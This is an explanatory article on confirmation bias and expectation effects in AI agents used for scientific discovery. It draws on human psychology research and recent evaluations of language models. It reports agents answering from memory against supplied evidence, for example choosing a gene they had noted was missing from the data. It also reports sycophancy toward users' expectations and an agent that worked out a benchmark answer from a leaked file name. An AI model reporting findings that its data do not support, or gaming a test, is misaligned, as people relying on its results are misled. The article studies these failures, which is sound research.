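# Confirmation bias and expectation effects in automated scientific discovery

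## Confirmation bias, expectation effects and how automated discovery works

Automated scientific discovery is the use of software to propose hypotheses, choose and run experiments, analyse the data and write up a conclusion, with little human help. An automated discovery system carries out several of these steps itself. Most of today's systems run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. They usually work as agents, meaning that the model runs in a loop in which it writes code or orders an experiment, reads the result, and then takes its next step.

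An automated discovery system can report the answer that somebody expected even when the data support a different one. Psychologists know this failure well in people and use two terms for it. Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held. An expectation effect is a change in the reported result caused by what the investigator, the user or the system expected or wanted to find. The two overlap but are not the same, because a biased search may still reach the right answer, and an expectation may change a result without any weighing of evidence, for example through the way a student handles a laboratory rat.

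Names for the software vary. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves "AI scientist" for a system that joins every step and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. He uses "agentic scientific system" for one that plans and runs research on a computer and need not interact with the physical world, and "self-driving laboratory" for one that selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed domain. The components of these systems are fairly standard. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list literature retrieval, execution of code and tools, several agents with separate roles (usually including a critic), repeated refinement, some form of memory and, in a minority of systems, control of laboratory hardware. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its prompts,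 tools and memory.

### The discovery loop

Take an invented case. A laboratory gives an agent a small lamp in a long, dark tank of water, with a light detector on a rail, and asks how brightness changes with distance. For a lamp in empty space the textbook answer is the inverse-square law: at twice the distance the detector reads a quarter as much. The water in this tank looks clear but absorbs a little of the light, so the brightness B at a distance of r metres really follows

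B = k · e^(−r/10) / r²

where k stands for the strength of the lamp and the exponential factor is the share of the light that gets through the water. The right answer is a familiar law with an extra factor on it.

The agent starts from a hypothesis, and the inverse-square law is the obvious one. Proposing it is not a mistake, but proposing it alone is riskier, because someone who considers only one explanation cannot interpret the data as support for another, as Nickerson (1998) points out in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research.

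The agent then chooses a test. Suppose it slides the detector from 10 to 50 centimetres. Over that range the exponential factor drops only from 0.99 to 0.95, a change that a detector with a 5 per cent error can hardly pick up. The readings will therefore fit the inverse-square law whether or not the water absorbs anything. At 5 metres the true reading is about 39 per cent below the inverse-square prediction, so one good measurement there would reveal the difference. People also tend to choose uninformative tests. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants must find the rule behind a triplet of numbers, and they mostly try triplets that fit their own guess.

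Suppose the agent does measure at 5 metres and the far readings come in low. To fit a law to them, the code must deal with stray light, detector drift and outliers, and there is more than one defensible way to handle each. If the agent looks for faults only when the fitted exponent differs from 2, it will remove the faults that push the exponent away from 2 and leave those that push it towards 2. Each correction may be sound, yet together they can still bias the result. Nickerson, following Collins and Pinch, describes a famous human case. After the 1919 eclipse expedition, Arthur Eddington had noisy photographs to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, and he used Einstein's theory to decide which photographs to count. Later observations confirmed the prediction, but the 1919 data supported it less firmly than the expedition claimed.

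In the revision step, the agent keeps the law, amends it or drops it. Nickerson describes how scientists faced with an awkward result usually challenge the data first, then complicate the theory just enough to explain the result, and if that fails, live with the anomaly for a while. In the tank example, suggesting that "the detector reads low at long range" would be challenging the data. That suspicion is reasonable, provided the agent then checks the detector.

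An agent can fit the same readings in dozens of ways within an hour, so either the model or the scaffold also has to choose which fit to keep. The system then writes a report, where it may claim that the experiment "confirms the inverse-square law" and leave out the range of distances, the discarded readings and the fits that gave another exponent. If the system stores that claim in its memory, the next run starts with a stronger expectation than the first, even though the evidence is no better.

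### Where the expectation comes from

Training is one source of bias. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model which learns from published science takes the field's consensus as its prior, the credence it gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. "Credence" here loosely means what training has inclined the model to answer. They add that preference optimisation, a later stage of training that shifts a model towards answers human raters like, narrows the range of hypotheses further because the raters share the same consensus. Models may also pick up habits of reasoning from their training text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBias* that human judgment errors pervade this text.

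The user's stated belief is another source of bias. A prompt such as "We expect an inverse-square law here; please verify" contains no evidence about the system being studied, but it indicates which answer will please the user. Research that Huang and colleagues cite traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, to training on human feedback. The prompt then supplies the opinion to agree with.

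A reward or selection rule can produce an expectation effect even if the model doesn't favour the expected result or misjudge the evidence. Suppose the agent's fits of the tank data scatter at random, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving an exponent close to 2. If the scaffold runs twenty independent fits and keeps the one closest to a textbook law, the chance that it reports an exponent close to 2 is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent.

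Finally, the published literature influences the agent twice, first as training text and again when the agent searches it during a run. A search for "light intensity and distance" returns many results on the inverse-square law and few on absorption in water. Journals' preference for positive results skews the literature further.

These sources need different remedies, and researchers can tell them apart by varying one while holding the rest fixed. They can delete the user's hint, swap the retrieved papers, or change the selection rule, and see whether the reported law changes when the readings stay the same. If an answer stays wrong through all three changes, the error probably comes from training or a mistake in the code. Huang and colleagues use the same logic when they define a cognitive bias in a language model as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that can be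 computed. They measure it by presenting each problem with and without the trigger. Software can have an expectation in this sense, regardless of what, if anything, the model believes.

### What the research on people established

Nickerson's review draws two distinctions that carry over to machines. The first is between deliberate and unwitting case-building. A defence lawyer gathers evidence for one side on purpose, whereas confirmation bias, as psychologists mostly use the term, is selectivity that the person is unaware of. Honest intentions therefore don't protect against it, and prompting an agent to be objective presumably doesn't either.

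Nickerson also distinguishes motivated from unmotivated bias. People defend beliefs they cherish, but they also favour hypotheses in which they have no stake, such as a guess they made a minute earlier about a number rule. Some of the psychologists he reviews attribute this to cognitive limits, saying that people attend to one hypothesis at a time and find it hard to think of what would count against it. Nickerson thinks that motives and cognitive limits both contribute. The unmotivated form matters more for automated discovery because it shows that one-sided testing does not require a wish for any particular answer.

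Scientists are also prone to confirmation bias. Nickerson cites a 1986 paper by Henrion and Fischhoff, which reported that Robert Millikan published 58 of his 107 observations when he measured the charge of the electron and left out those that did not fit his hypothesis. This figure is second-hand, and the count alone is not enough to tell whether the omitted observations were bad measurements or unwelcome ones. The case is relevant here because readers of Millikan's published paper could not have told either.

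The psychologist Robert Rosenthal began a separate line of experiments on expectation effects in the 1950s. Rosenthal and Fode (1963) wrote in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* that nobody had yet systematically tested whether experimenters can get from their subjects the data they expect or want. Rosenthal tested this by studying the experimenters themselves. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) summarises three studies in which 30 experimenters showed photographs of faces to about 375 people and asked them to rate each face from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Most people would rate these faces near the middle. Before the sessions, half the experimenters were told that their subjects would average about +5 and the other half were told about −5, but all of them read out identical instructions. In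 each study, every experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones.

The rat studies worked the same way. Researchers told students that their rats came from a "bright" or a "dull" strain, and the students then trained them in mazes and in Skinner boxes, cages in which an animal learns to work for a reward. The supposedly bright rats learned better, with p-values of .01 and .02. When the researchers revealed the deception, the students with "dull" rats agreed that the others had been taken in but insisted that their own rats really were dull.

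Of the twenty studies in the programme, twelve allowed a test for the effect, and all twelve showed it to some degree, the weakest at a significance level of .08. But they came from one research group, and many were unpublished manuscripts or student theses. A separate thesis with eight experimenters found no effect, though Rosenthal doubted that they had absorbed the intended expectations. The effect was moderate in size. Among 36 experimenters with little or no pay and no instruction to bias their results, expectation accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in the data they collected. Among 30 with stronger incentives or more explicit instructions to bias their results, the correlation was slightly negative, as if they were overcorrecting. Expecting a result evidently differs from wanting it. The students working with rats all wanted quick learners, because good performance let them finish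 and move on, but those who expected dull rats still got poor performance.

The channels matter most for the comparison with machines. Much of the influence ran through voice and gesture, to which a lamp in a tank is deaf, and Rosenthal himself recommended automated set-ups where they were feasible, to take the experimenter out of the room. Other channels would survive automation:

- Recording and arithmetic errors were few, but the more biased experimenters tended to make more and larger ones in favour of their hypothesis.
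- Early results shaped later ones. When accomplices posing as the first two subjects gave the expected ratings, the experimenter got more of the expected ratings from the four real subjects who followed.
- Expectations passed down the line. Fourteen experimenters each trained two assistants without telling them what to expect, and the assistants' bias still correlated at .67 with that of their supervisors.

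An agent also reads early results before it orders the next experiment and takes instructions from someone with a view. Tests are needed to find out whether expectations affect an agent's work in these two ways, as they did people's work in Ohio and North Dakota, because the analogy alone is not enough evidence.

Blinding is the classical answer to observer bias. The James Lind Library's *A brief history of the evolution of methods* describes observer biases as a particular problem when people think they already know what a treatment does. If the person judging the outcome does not know who received the treatment, that belief cannot bias the judgment. According to the same history, blinding apparently originated in exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century, well before doctors adopted it. In a double-blind trial, neither patient nor physician knows which substance the patient has taken.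 Rosenthal warned that blinding often fails in practice because the two learn too much from each other as they talk.

Software makes part of this easier. A laboratory can keep the user's hunch out of the prompt and make the agent fix its rule for discarding readings before it sees a fitted exponent. It is harder to blind the agent to the inverse-square law, which its model learned in training.

### When relying on a prior is rational

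Nor would it want to. A chemist who discarded the conservation of mass whenever a balance misbehaved would get nowhere, and an agent with no priors would have to treat every curve through the tank data as equally plausible. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Write F for the familiar law, R for a rival and D for the data. Then

log [P(R | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(R) / P(F)] + log [P(D | R) / P(D | F)]

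The left side is the log-odds for the rival after the data. It is the sum of the log-odds before the data and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under the rival than under the familiar law.

Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the inverse-square law over a rival law that adds absorption, and the readings at 5 metres are 1,000 times more likely under the rival. The odds are then about 10 to 1 for the rival (1,000 divided by 99), or a probability of 91 per cent. An agent that still reports the plain inverse-square law as the finding has made an error, but starting at 99 to 1 was not the error. If the readings had been only ten times more likely under the rival, the same prior would have left odds of almost 10 to 1 for the inverse-square law, and keeping it would have been correct.

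A prior becomes a bias when something corrupts the second term. One way is to look at only half of the ratio. Nickerson describes an experiment in which people must decide whether a patient with symptoms X and Y has disease A or disease B. They are told how common X is among people with A and can ask for one more fact. Most ask how common Y is among people with A. That cannot help on its own, but the frequency of X among people with B would. A second way is to choose a poor test. Readings close to the lamp are about equally likely under both laws, so each has a likelihood ratio near 1, whose logarithm is near 0, and a hundred of them add almost nothing. A third way is to count the prior twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to throw out readings that disagree with it.

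But suspicion of the data can be legitimate, and the arithmetic shows how much is justified. Suppose the detector has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would produce low readings just as readily as absorption does. However precise the data look, they can then be at most about 100 times likelier under the absorption hypothesis, and the odds come out roughly even. The rational response is to repeat the measurement with a different detector. If the second detector agrees and its faults are independent of the first's, the odds rise by another factor of about 100, to about 100 to 1 for absorption. This is why no astronomer gives up Kepler's laws over a single observation, an example Nickerson borrows in his partial defence of scientific conservatism. He also cites polywater, a supposed new form of water that was the subject of hundreds of research projects after its discovery in the 1960s, as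 a case where more conservatism would have served science better.

A harder problem is whether the odds of 99 to 1 were right to begin with. The inverse-square law is well known because it describes light from lamps and stars in empty or nearly empty space, so how often it appears in print is a poor guide to how likely it is to hold in a tank of water. Yet how readily a language model gives an answer depends at least partly on how familiar that answer is. Dan Shechtman discovered quasicrystals in 1982 when he saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers thought was impossible. As a warning, Bisht and colleagues suggest that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. This is conjecture, and human crystallographers were themselves hostile to the finding for years. Their initial doubts were reasonable given the odds, and became bias only when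 they failed to weaken as the evidence accumulated.

### DENDRAL and the language-model agent

A strong prior is much easier to tell from a bias when the prior is visible, as it was in DENDRAL, a program that researchers at Stanford began in 1965. Its task was to find the "most plausible hypothesis of organic structure" for a given mass spectrum, the record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969, *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*). An algorithm defined every arrangement of the atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow, and rules from expert chemists then cut the list down. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) stresses that the chemists' rules sat in a separate knowledge base that users could edit. The program had many expectations and some blind spots, since its earliest version could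 not generate molecules with rings, but a chemist could read the rule that had eliminated a structure and change it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with present agents, whose behaviour comes from statistical regularities that the model picked up in training. An agent does leave a trace, a full log of its code, results and discarded attempts, and a reader can label each step in it as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. The trace may show that the agent dropped the readings at 5 metres, but it doesn't show what odds the agent had put on the inverse-square law beforehand unless somebody made the agent state them.

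## Choosing tests that cannot refute the hypothesis

The agent that measured only close to its lamp chose tests that could hardly refute the inverse-square law. Psychologists have studied this mistake since 1960 with Wason's game about number triples, which researchers have recently given to language models.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. The students tried to find the rule by writing down their own triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule they announced was wrong, he told them so and let them continue, for up to 45 minutes.

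The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". The most common first announcement was much narrower, that the numbers go up in steps of two. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, heard "yes" each time, and announced the steps-of-two rule. These were compatible tests, triples that fit her current guess. They could not refute it, because every triple that goes up in twos is also in increasing order. To refute it, she needed a "yes" to an incompatible test, a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 4, 9. Testing 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, because it breaks both her guess and the true rule, so she would have heard the "no" she expected.

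Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, 15 had not tried a single triple that conflicted with their stated reasons. For each student, Wason compared every stated reason with the triple it came with and all later triples, then divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones. The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six who were right the first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong.

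The successful students also ran more tests before committing to an answer, 8.0 on average against 3.7. Because Wason also checked each reason against later triples, a student who kept changing her mind would have scored a high ratio even if she never tried to refute a guess. The ratio therefore reflects both how willing students were to test against their guesses and how readily they dropped them.

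Wason didn't think the right test was hard to find. A student can choose a triple that resembles the earlier successful ones but violates the current guess, without having a rival rule in mind.

### When a compatible test can refute

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) objected that compatible tests fail in Wason's game because he designed the game so that they would. They called testing cases where one expects a "yes" the positive test strategy, and argued that it is often a good one.

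Suppose the student again guesses "up in steps of two", but the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", which 2, 4, 6 also fits. The compatible triple 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and refutes the guess. Incompatible triples cannot refute it here, because a triple that doesn't go up in twos can't be three consecutive even numbers, so it always gets the "no" the student expects. If the two rules only partly overlap, either kind of test can refute the guess.

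| True rule, when the guess is "up in steps of two" | Compatible tests | Incompatible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers (broader than the guess) | Always "yes"; cannot refute | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and refutes |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower) | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes | Always "no"; cannot refute |
| Three even numbers (overlapping) | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and refutes | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and refutes |

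Investigators rarely know which row they are in, but they may have a rough idea of how common the thing they are studying is. Write p(t) for the share of all cases that really have the property, and p(h) for the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let z₊ be the chance that a compatible test refutes the hypothesis and z₋ the chance that an incompatible test does. Then

z₊ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z₋ · (1 − p(h))/p(h)

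If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that p(h) and p(t) both equal p, this reduces to

z₊ = z₋ · (1 − p)/p

When a property applies to fewer than half of all cases, compatible tests are therefore more likely to refute a hypothesis about it. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a hypothesis identifies 1 per cent of people as having it, half of them wrongly. Examining someone the hypothesis identifies will expose an error half the time, while examining anyone else will reveal a patient it missed about once in 200 tries.

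Wason's game does not meet the condition about size. Roughly one in six triples drawn from a large range is in increasing order, but only a tiny fraction go up in steps of two. The guess therefore covers far too few triples, and only triples that don't fit it could refute it.

Klayman and Ha conclude that psychologists had conflated two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no", and testing cases that are likely to prove it wrong. Only the second is good advice in general. In the tank, for example, an agent that believes the inverse-square law expects it to hold at both 50 centimetres and 5 metres. Both readings are therefore compatible tests, but only the one at 5 metres could show that the law fails. Counting compatible tests wouldn't reveal whether an agent had tested the law carefully.

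### Language models in the same game

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the game for language models. Each episode opens with a triple that fits a hidden rule. The model guesses the rule, proposes a triple, is told whether that triple fits, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses. The rules come in sets of four, and some triples fit every rule in a set. For example, −77, 75, −47 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3", and each of these is the hidden rule in a separate episode. Four sets of four rules, with five opening triples per set, make 80 test episodes.

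An episode counts as a success if any of the model's guesses matches the hidden rule, even if the model later drops that guess. This standard is generous, since a discovery system has to commit to one answer.

To classify a test, a second language model turns the player's latest guess into a short program, which then checks the proposed triple. One of the researchers went through 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The ratio is

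I:C = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I₈₀) / (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₈₀)

where Iₑ and Cₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in episode e, up to the first correct guess, or to the end if there was none. A model that runs seven compatible tests for every incompatible one scores about 0.14. These values are not on the same scale as Wason's 1.79 and 0.24, because he also compared reasons with later triples and averaged over people.

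Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven models, but only eight are distinct, because they count Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B twice, once with "thinking mode" and once without. In this mode, a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o played without it, and QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro played with it. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer, stronger models may have quite different ratios.

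With instructions close to Wason's own, all eleven entries ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6 per cent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o found the rule in 11 per cent of episodes, always with its first guess and before running any tests, so testing never led it to the rule.

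Across models and prompts, a higher ratio went with more success, and the correlation was statistically significant both with and without thinking. This could be only because stronger models do everything better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had both the highest success rate and the highest ratio of the thinking models. Comparing episodes within each model rules out differences in strength between models, but the results were mixed. Under the standard prompt, four of the six thinking models had a higher ratio in the episodes they solved than in those they didn't, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had a lower one.

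Longer reasoning complicates the link further. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B solved 33 per cent of episodes with a ratio of 0.50. With thinking, it wrote about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a turn instead of 7 and solved 41 per cent, but its ratio fell to 0.14. The share of episodes it solved after a wrong first guess, and so with the help of tests, rose more, from 10 to 26 per cent. The two smaller Qwen3 models also solved more episodes with thinking, and their ratios also fell. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that thinking mode doesn't help by reducing confirmation bias.

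Klayman and Ha's objection may explain part of this. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, however. When the opening triple is 97, 67, 37, the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", the compatible triple 4, 6, 8 refutes the guess and no incompatible triple can. In such cases, a good test lowers the ratio. A model that reasons at length may also choose more varied compatible triples or infer more from each answer, and the ratio doesn't measure either of these.

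### Two prompts from studies of people

Psychologists have found ways to help people at this game, and Jhaveri and colleagues turned two of them into prompts.

Dual-Goal labels triples that fit the hidden rule DAX and all others MED. The model has to state a rule for each, and the feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, this relabelling greatly improved people's success, even though they ran fewer incompatible tests than usual. They still preferred tests that they expected to fit a hypothesis, but they treated MED as a second hypothesis and looked for examples of it too.

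Under Think-in-Opposites, the model picks a feature of the example triple, imagines a triple with the opposite feature, and tests whether the new triple still fits the rule. If the example goes up, it tries one that goes down. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) reported that a short training session of this kind helped more people find Wason's rule, and find it sooner. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reported a later experiment in which thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate, and participants didn't need more triples.

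The main result for the language models is a rise in average success from 42 to 56 per cent. That average covers only the six entries with thinking mode and pools the two prompts. The table gives the success rates separately, with the ratio in brackets for Qwen3-32B. The means are calculated from Jhaveri and colleagues' results for each model.

| | Standard prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
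|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six entries with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Mean of five entries without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |

Without thinking mode, Dual-Goal reduced performance. Qwen3-32B lost more than two thirds of its successes, and the remaining ones were all first guesses. Think-in-Opposites never lowered a success rate, but without thinking mode it added only six points on average and didn't reliably change the ratio. Even where Dual-Goal raised the overall success rate, it didn't help with every type of rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent on rules about positive and negative signs but fell from 87 to 53 per cent on rules about odd and even numbers, though each figure is based on only 15 episodes. Prompts against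 other biases have also had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that such prompts made three older models much less likely to favour the first option in a list, but slightly less accurate on judgment and decision problems.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to test triples that contradict its idea, so a higher ratio partly reflects the model following instructions, and success is the better measure. In a side experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The ratio still correlated with success, but weakly (0.34). Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79 per cent. Jhaveri and colleagues think the game had become too easy for the prompt to make much difference, which may be right. Still, this was the only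 experiment that held the models' initial expectations fixed, and it gives little support for the claim that more incompatible tests cause more success.

### Training on the better tests

A prompt has to be supplied every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train a model to test this way without one. They had a model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites instructions, removed those instructions from the transcripts, and fine-tuned a model to reproduce the turns containing tests, including those from failed games.

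After training on its own games in this way, Qwen3-32B solved 64 per cent of episodes with the standard prompt, up from 41 per cent. Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 35 per cent, just short of statistical significance. Qwen3-8B did better when trained on Qwen3-32B's games, solving 44 per cent if the larger model had played with the standard prompt and 59 per cent if it had used Think-in-Opposites. More than half of the rise from 21 to 59 per cent therefore came from learning from the larger model, and the rest from the Think-in-Opposites prompt.

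They then tried the trained models on two other tasks. The Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children, uses a machine that turns on when the right objects are on it. The player must find out which of four or eight objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them, at least one, or exactly one. Qwen3-32B, trained only on number triples, improved from 57 to 77 per cent, but the untrained model reached 86 per cent when prompted to think in opposites. Qwen3-8B improved only from 32 to 34 per cent.

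In the mathematics test, the researchers told a model whenever its answer was wrong and gave it up to five more attempts. Here the small model, Qwen3-8B, gained most, going from 33 to 60 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition problems and from 30 to 40 per cent on a harder set called Beyond AIME. Qwen3-32B's gains, from 73 to 80 per cent and from 52 to 54 per cent, could be due to chance.

Each model showed clear transfer from the training on only one of the two tasks, and that task differed between the models. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less room to improve at mathematics. The Blicket result is more relevant to discovery because the model still had to choose its own tests. In the mathematics test, the model was told when it was wrong, so it never had to look for a refutation. The test measured whether it would then try another approach, which is closer to revising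 a belief than to testing one. The researchers also did not run the mathematics test on a model trained on ordinary number games, so some of the gain may come from practice at long exchanges of any kind.

### From number triples to experiments and data

The game isolates one step of research, choosing tests. The feedback is always correct and nobody has a career or a favourite theory at stake, so noise or a user's wishes can't explain why a model runs seven compatible tests for each incompatible one. This is good evidence that the language models in these experiments chose tests one-sidedly even without scientific content. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) extends the task from number rules to hidden semantic properties, which are closer to the concepts that scientists work with.

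But the game's simplicity limits how far its results apply to a laboratory. Klayman and Ha note that tasks of this kind assume error-free feedback and a single correct rule, with every other rule equally wrong. In a laboratory, detectors have faults, and a law that is 1 per cent off may be good enough. Tests in the game also use no resources. An agent with a week of machine time and a choice between two experiments has to weigh how likely each is to refute the hypothesis against the resources it would use, and no ratio of past tests can determine which one to run.

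The versions for language models also leave out the decision to stop, because the models had to play all 45 rounds. Wason's unsuccessful students announced a rule after fewer than four triples on average, and stopping early may have hurt them as much as choosing triples badly. A discovery system usually decides when to stop testing, so it could stop too early, and these experiments could not have detected that error.

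Wason's paper has an example that is more useful for the analysis of existing data than the number triples. Suppose someone proposes that a deficit of some substance in the blood is uniquely tied to a symptom. An agent that selects the patients with the deficit and finds the symptom in all of them has shown that the deficit leads to the symptom. It hasn't shown that the symptom indicates the deficit, because it has filtered out any patients who have the symptom without the deficit. It could search for them among everyone without the deficit, but this is slow if the symptom is rare. By Klayman and Ha's arithmetic, the agent will usually find exceptions faster by checking the blood of patients who have the symptom. In the disease example above, half of all patients fall outside the group that the hypothesis marks, so checking a known patient exposes the error half the time instead of once in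 200.

Jhaveri and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their remedies help in scientific discovery. Designers need not wait for models to learn to seek refutation, because the scaffold can require a test that could refute the hypothesis, as some systems already do. Someone still has to specify which test. In the tank, "try a case that the hypothesis excludes" would be the wrong instruction, because the inverse-square law covers every distance on the rail and so excludes none of them.

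## Familiar answers that override the data

Suppose the laboratory moves its lamp from the tank of water to a long, dark, empty room. The inverse-square law holds there to within the detector's precision, so an agent that reports it is right. But the agent may have worked the law out from the readings, or it may have just remembered it. The report would look the same either way, and the trace might too, since an agent can run a good fit and still take its answer from memory. The difference matters only once the lamp is back in the water, and by then the laboratory may trust the agent because of its success in the room.

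In many tests of automated discovery systems, the tester gives an agent a question and a data file, then compares its answer with a fixed key, often the conclusion of a published study. A language model may well have seen that conclusion in training, so a correct answer may not come from the data. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) makes a similar point about physics problems, that accuracy cannot in principle distinguish understanding from earlier exposure to similar problems.

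Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give a short proof that inspecting a single run can't show whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence. For any trace and final answer, one can describe two agents that would produce exactly that trace and answer on the data at hand, only one of which would change its answer if the evidence changed. Anyone who looks only at the original run has to give both agents the same mark. The proof establishes only that both kinds of agent are possible, so finding out which kind today's agents are requires changing the data.

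### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded when it depends on the supplied data and changes when the evidence in that data changes. They test for this by editing the data file while keeping the question the same. Most of their questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark with multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in many individual cells. One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the listed answer is PECAM1.

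For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a reference statistic that determines which option the data support. In this example, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 scores highest in the original file. They then made three edited versions of the file and recalculated the statistic for each to check that the edit had worked.

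The null version shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. These changes don't affect the evidence, so the answer should stay the same. All sixteen runs on this question answered PECAM1 on both the original file and the null version.

In the withdrawn version, the file no longer contains PECAM1. The data can't settle the question, so a grounded agent should change its answer or report that the evidence is missing. All sixteen runs still answered PECAM1. In its three runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated that the data could not settle the question, but it had to pick one of the four genes. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

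The reversed version swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 had the endothelial profile and became the answer the data supported. Five runs answered PAX7, three by Haiku 4.5 and two by GPT-5.6-Terra. The other eleven still answered PECAM1, including every run by Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

Evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA, combines these responses. Write a(E), a(W) and a(R) for the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed files, c for the key, and c′ for the option that the reversed file supports. Then

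EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′ ]

where flag(W) means that the agent states that the withdrawn file does not support an answer. On the hamstring question, accuracy was 16 out of 16 but EGA was 3 out of 16, because only Haiku's runs met all three conditions. A stricter variant requires the flag, so that an agent gets no credit for merely switching to another answer when the evidence disappears.

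The method works only if the files differ in nothing but the evidence. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li therefore ran every version, including the original, through the same program before use. They also started each run in a fresh workspace without web access and used the same prompt for every version of a question.

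### How often the answers followed the evidence

BAISBench has 193 questions of this type, but Zhang and Li found only 22 that can be answered with a single statistic from the supplied data. They dropped four because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer key, leaving 18. Three Claude models ran in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI, both general-purpose coding agents, with three runs per file. Sonnet 5 also ran once per file in Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research.

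| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not run | 67% | 39% |

The three Claude Code agents averaged 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent with only the question and a short background. Their average EGA was 41 per cent. Null edits changed their answers no more often than rerunning the same file did, so chance variation explains little of their response to the other edits.

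On reversed files, these agents switched to the newly supported option in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. On withdrawn files, they said in 35 per cent of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer, partly because the questions had no option for insufficient data.

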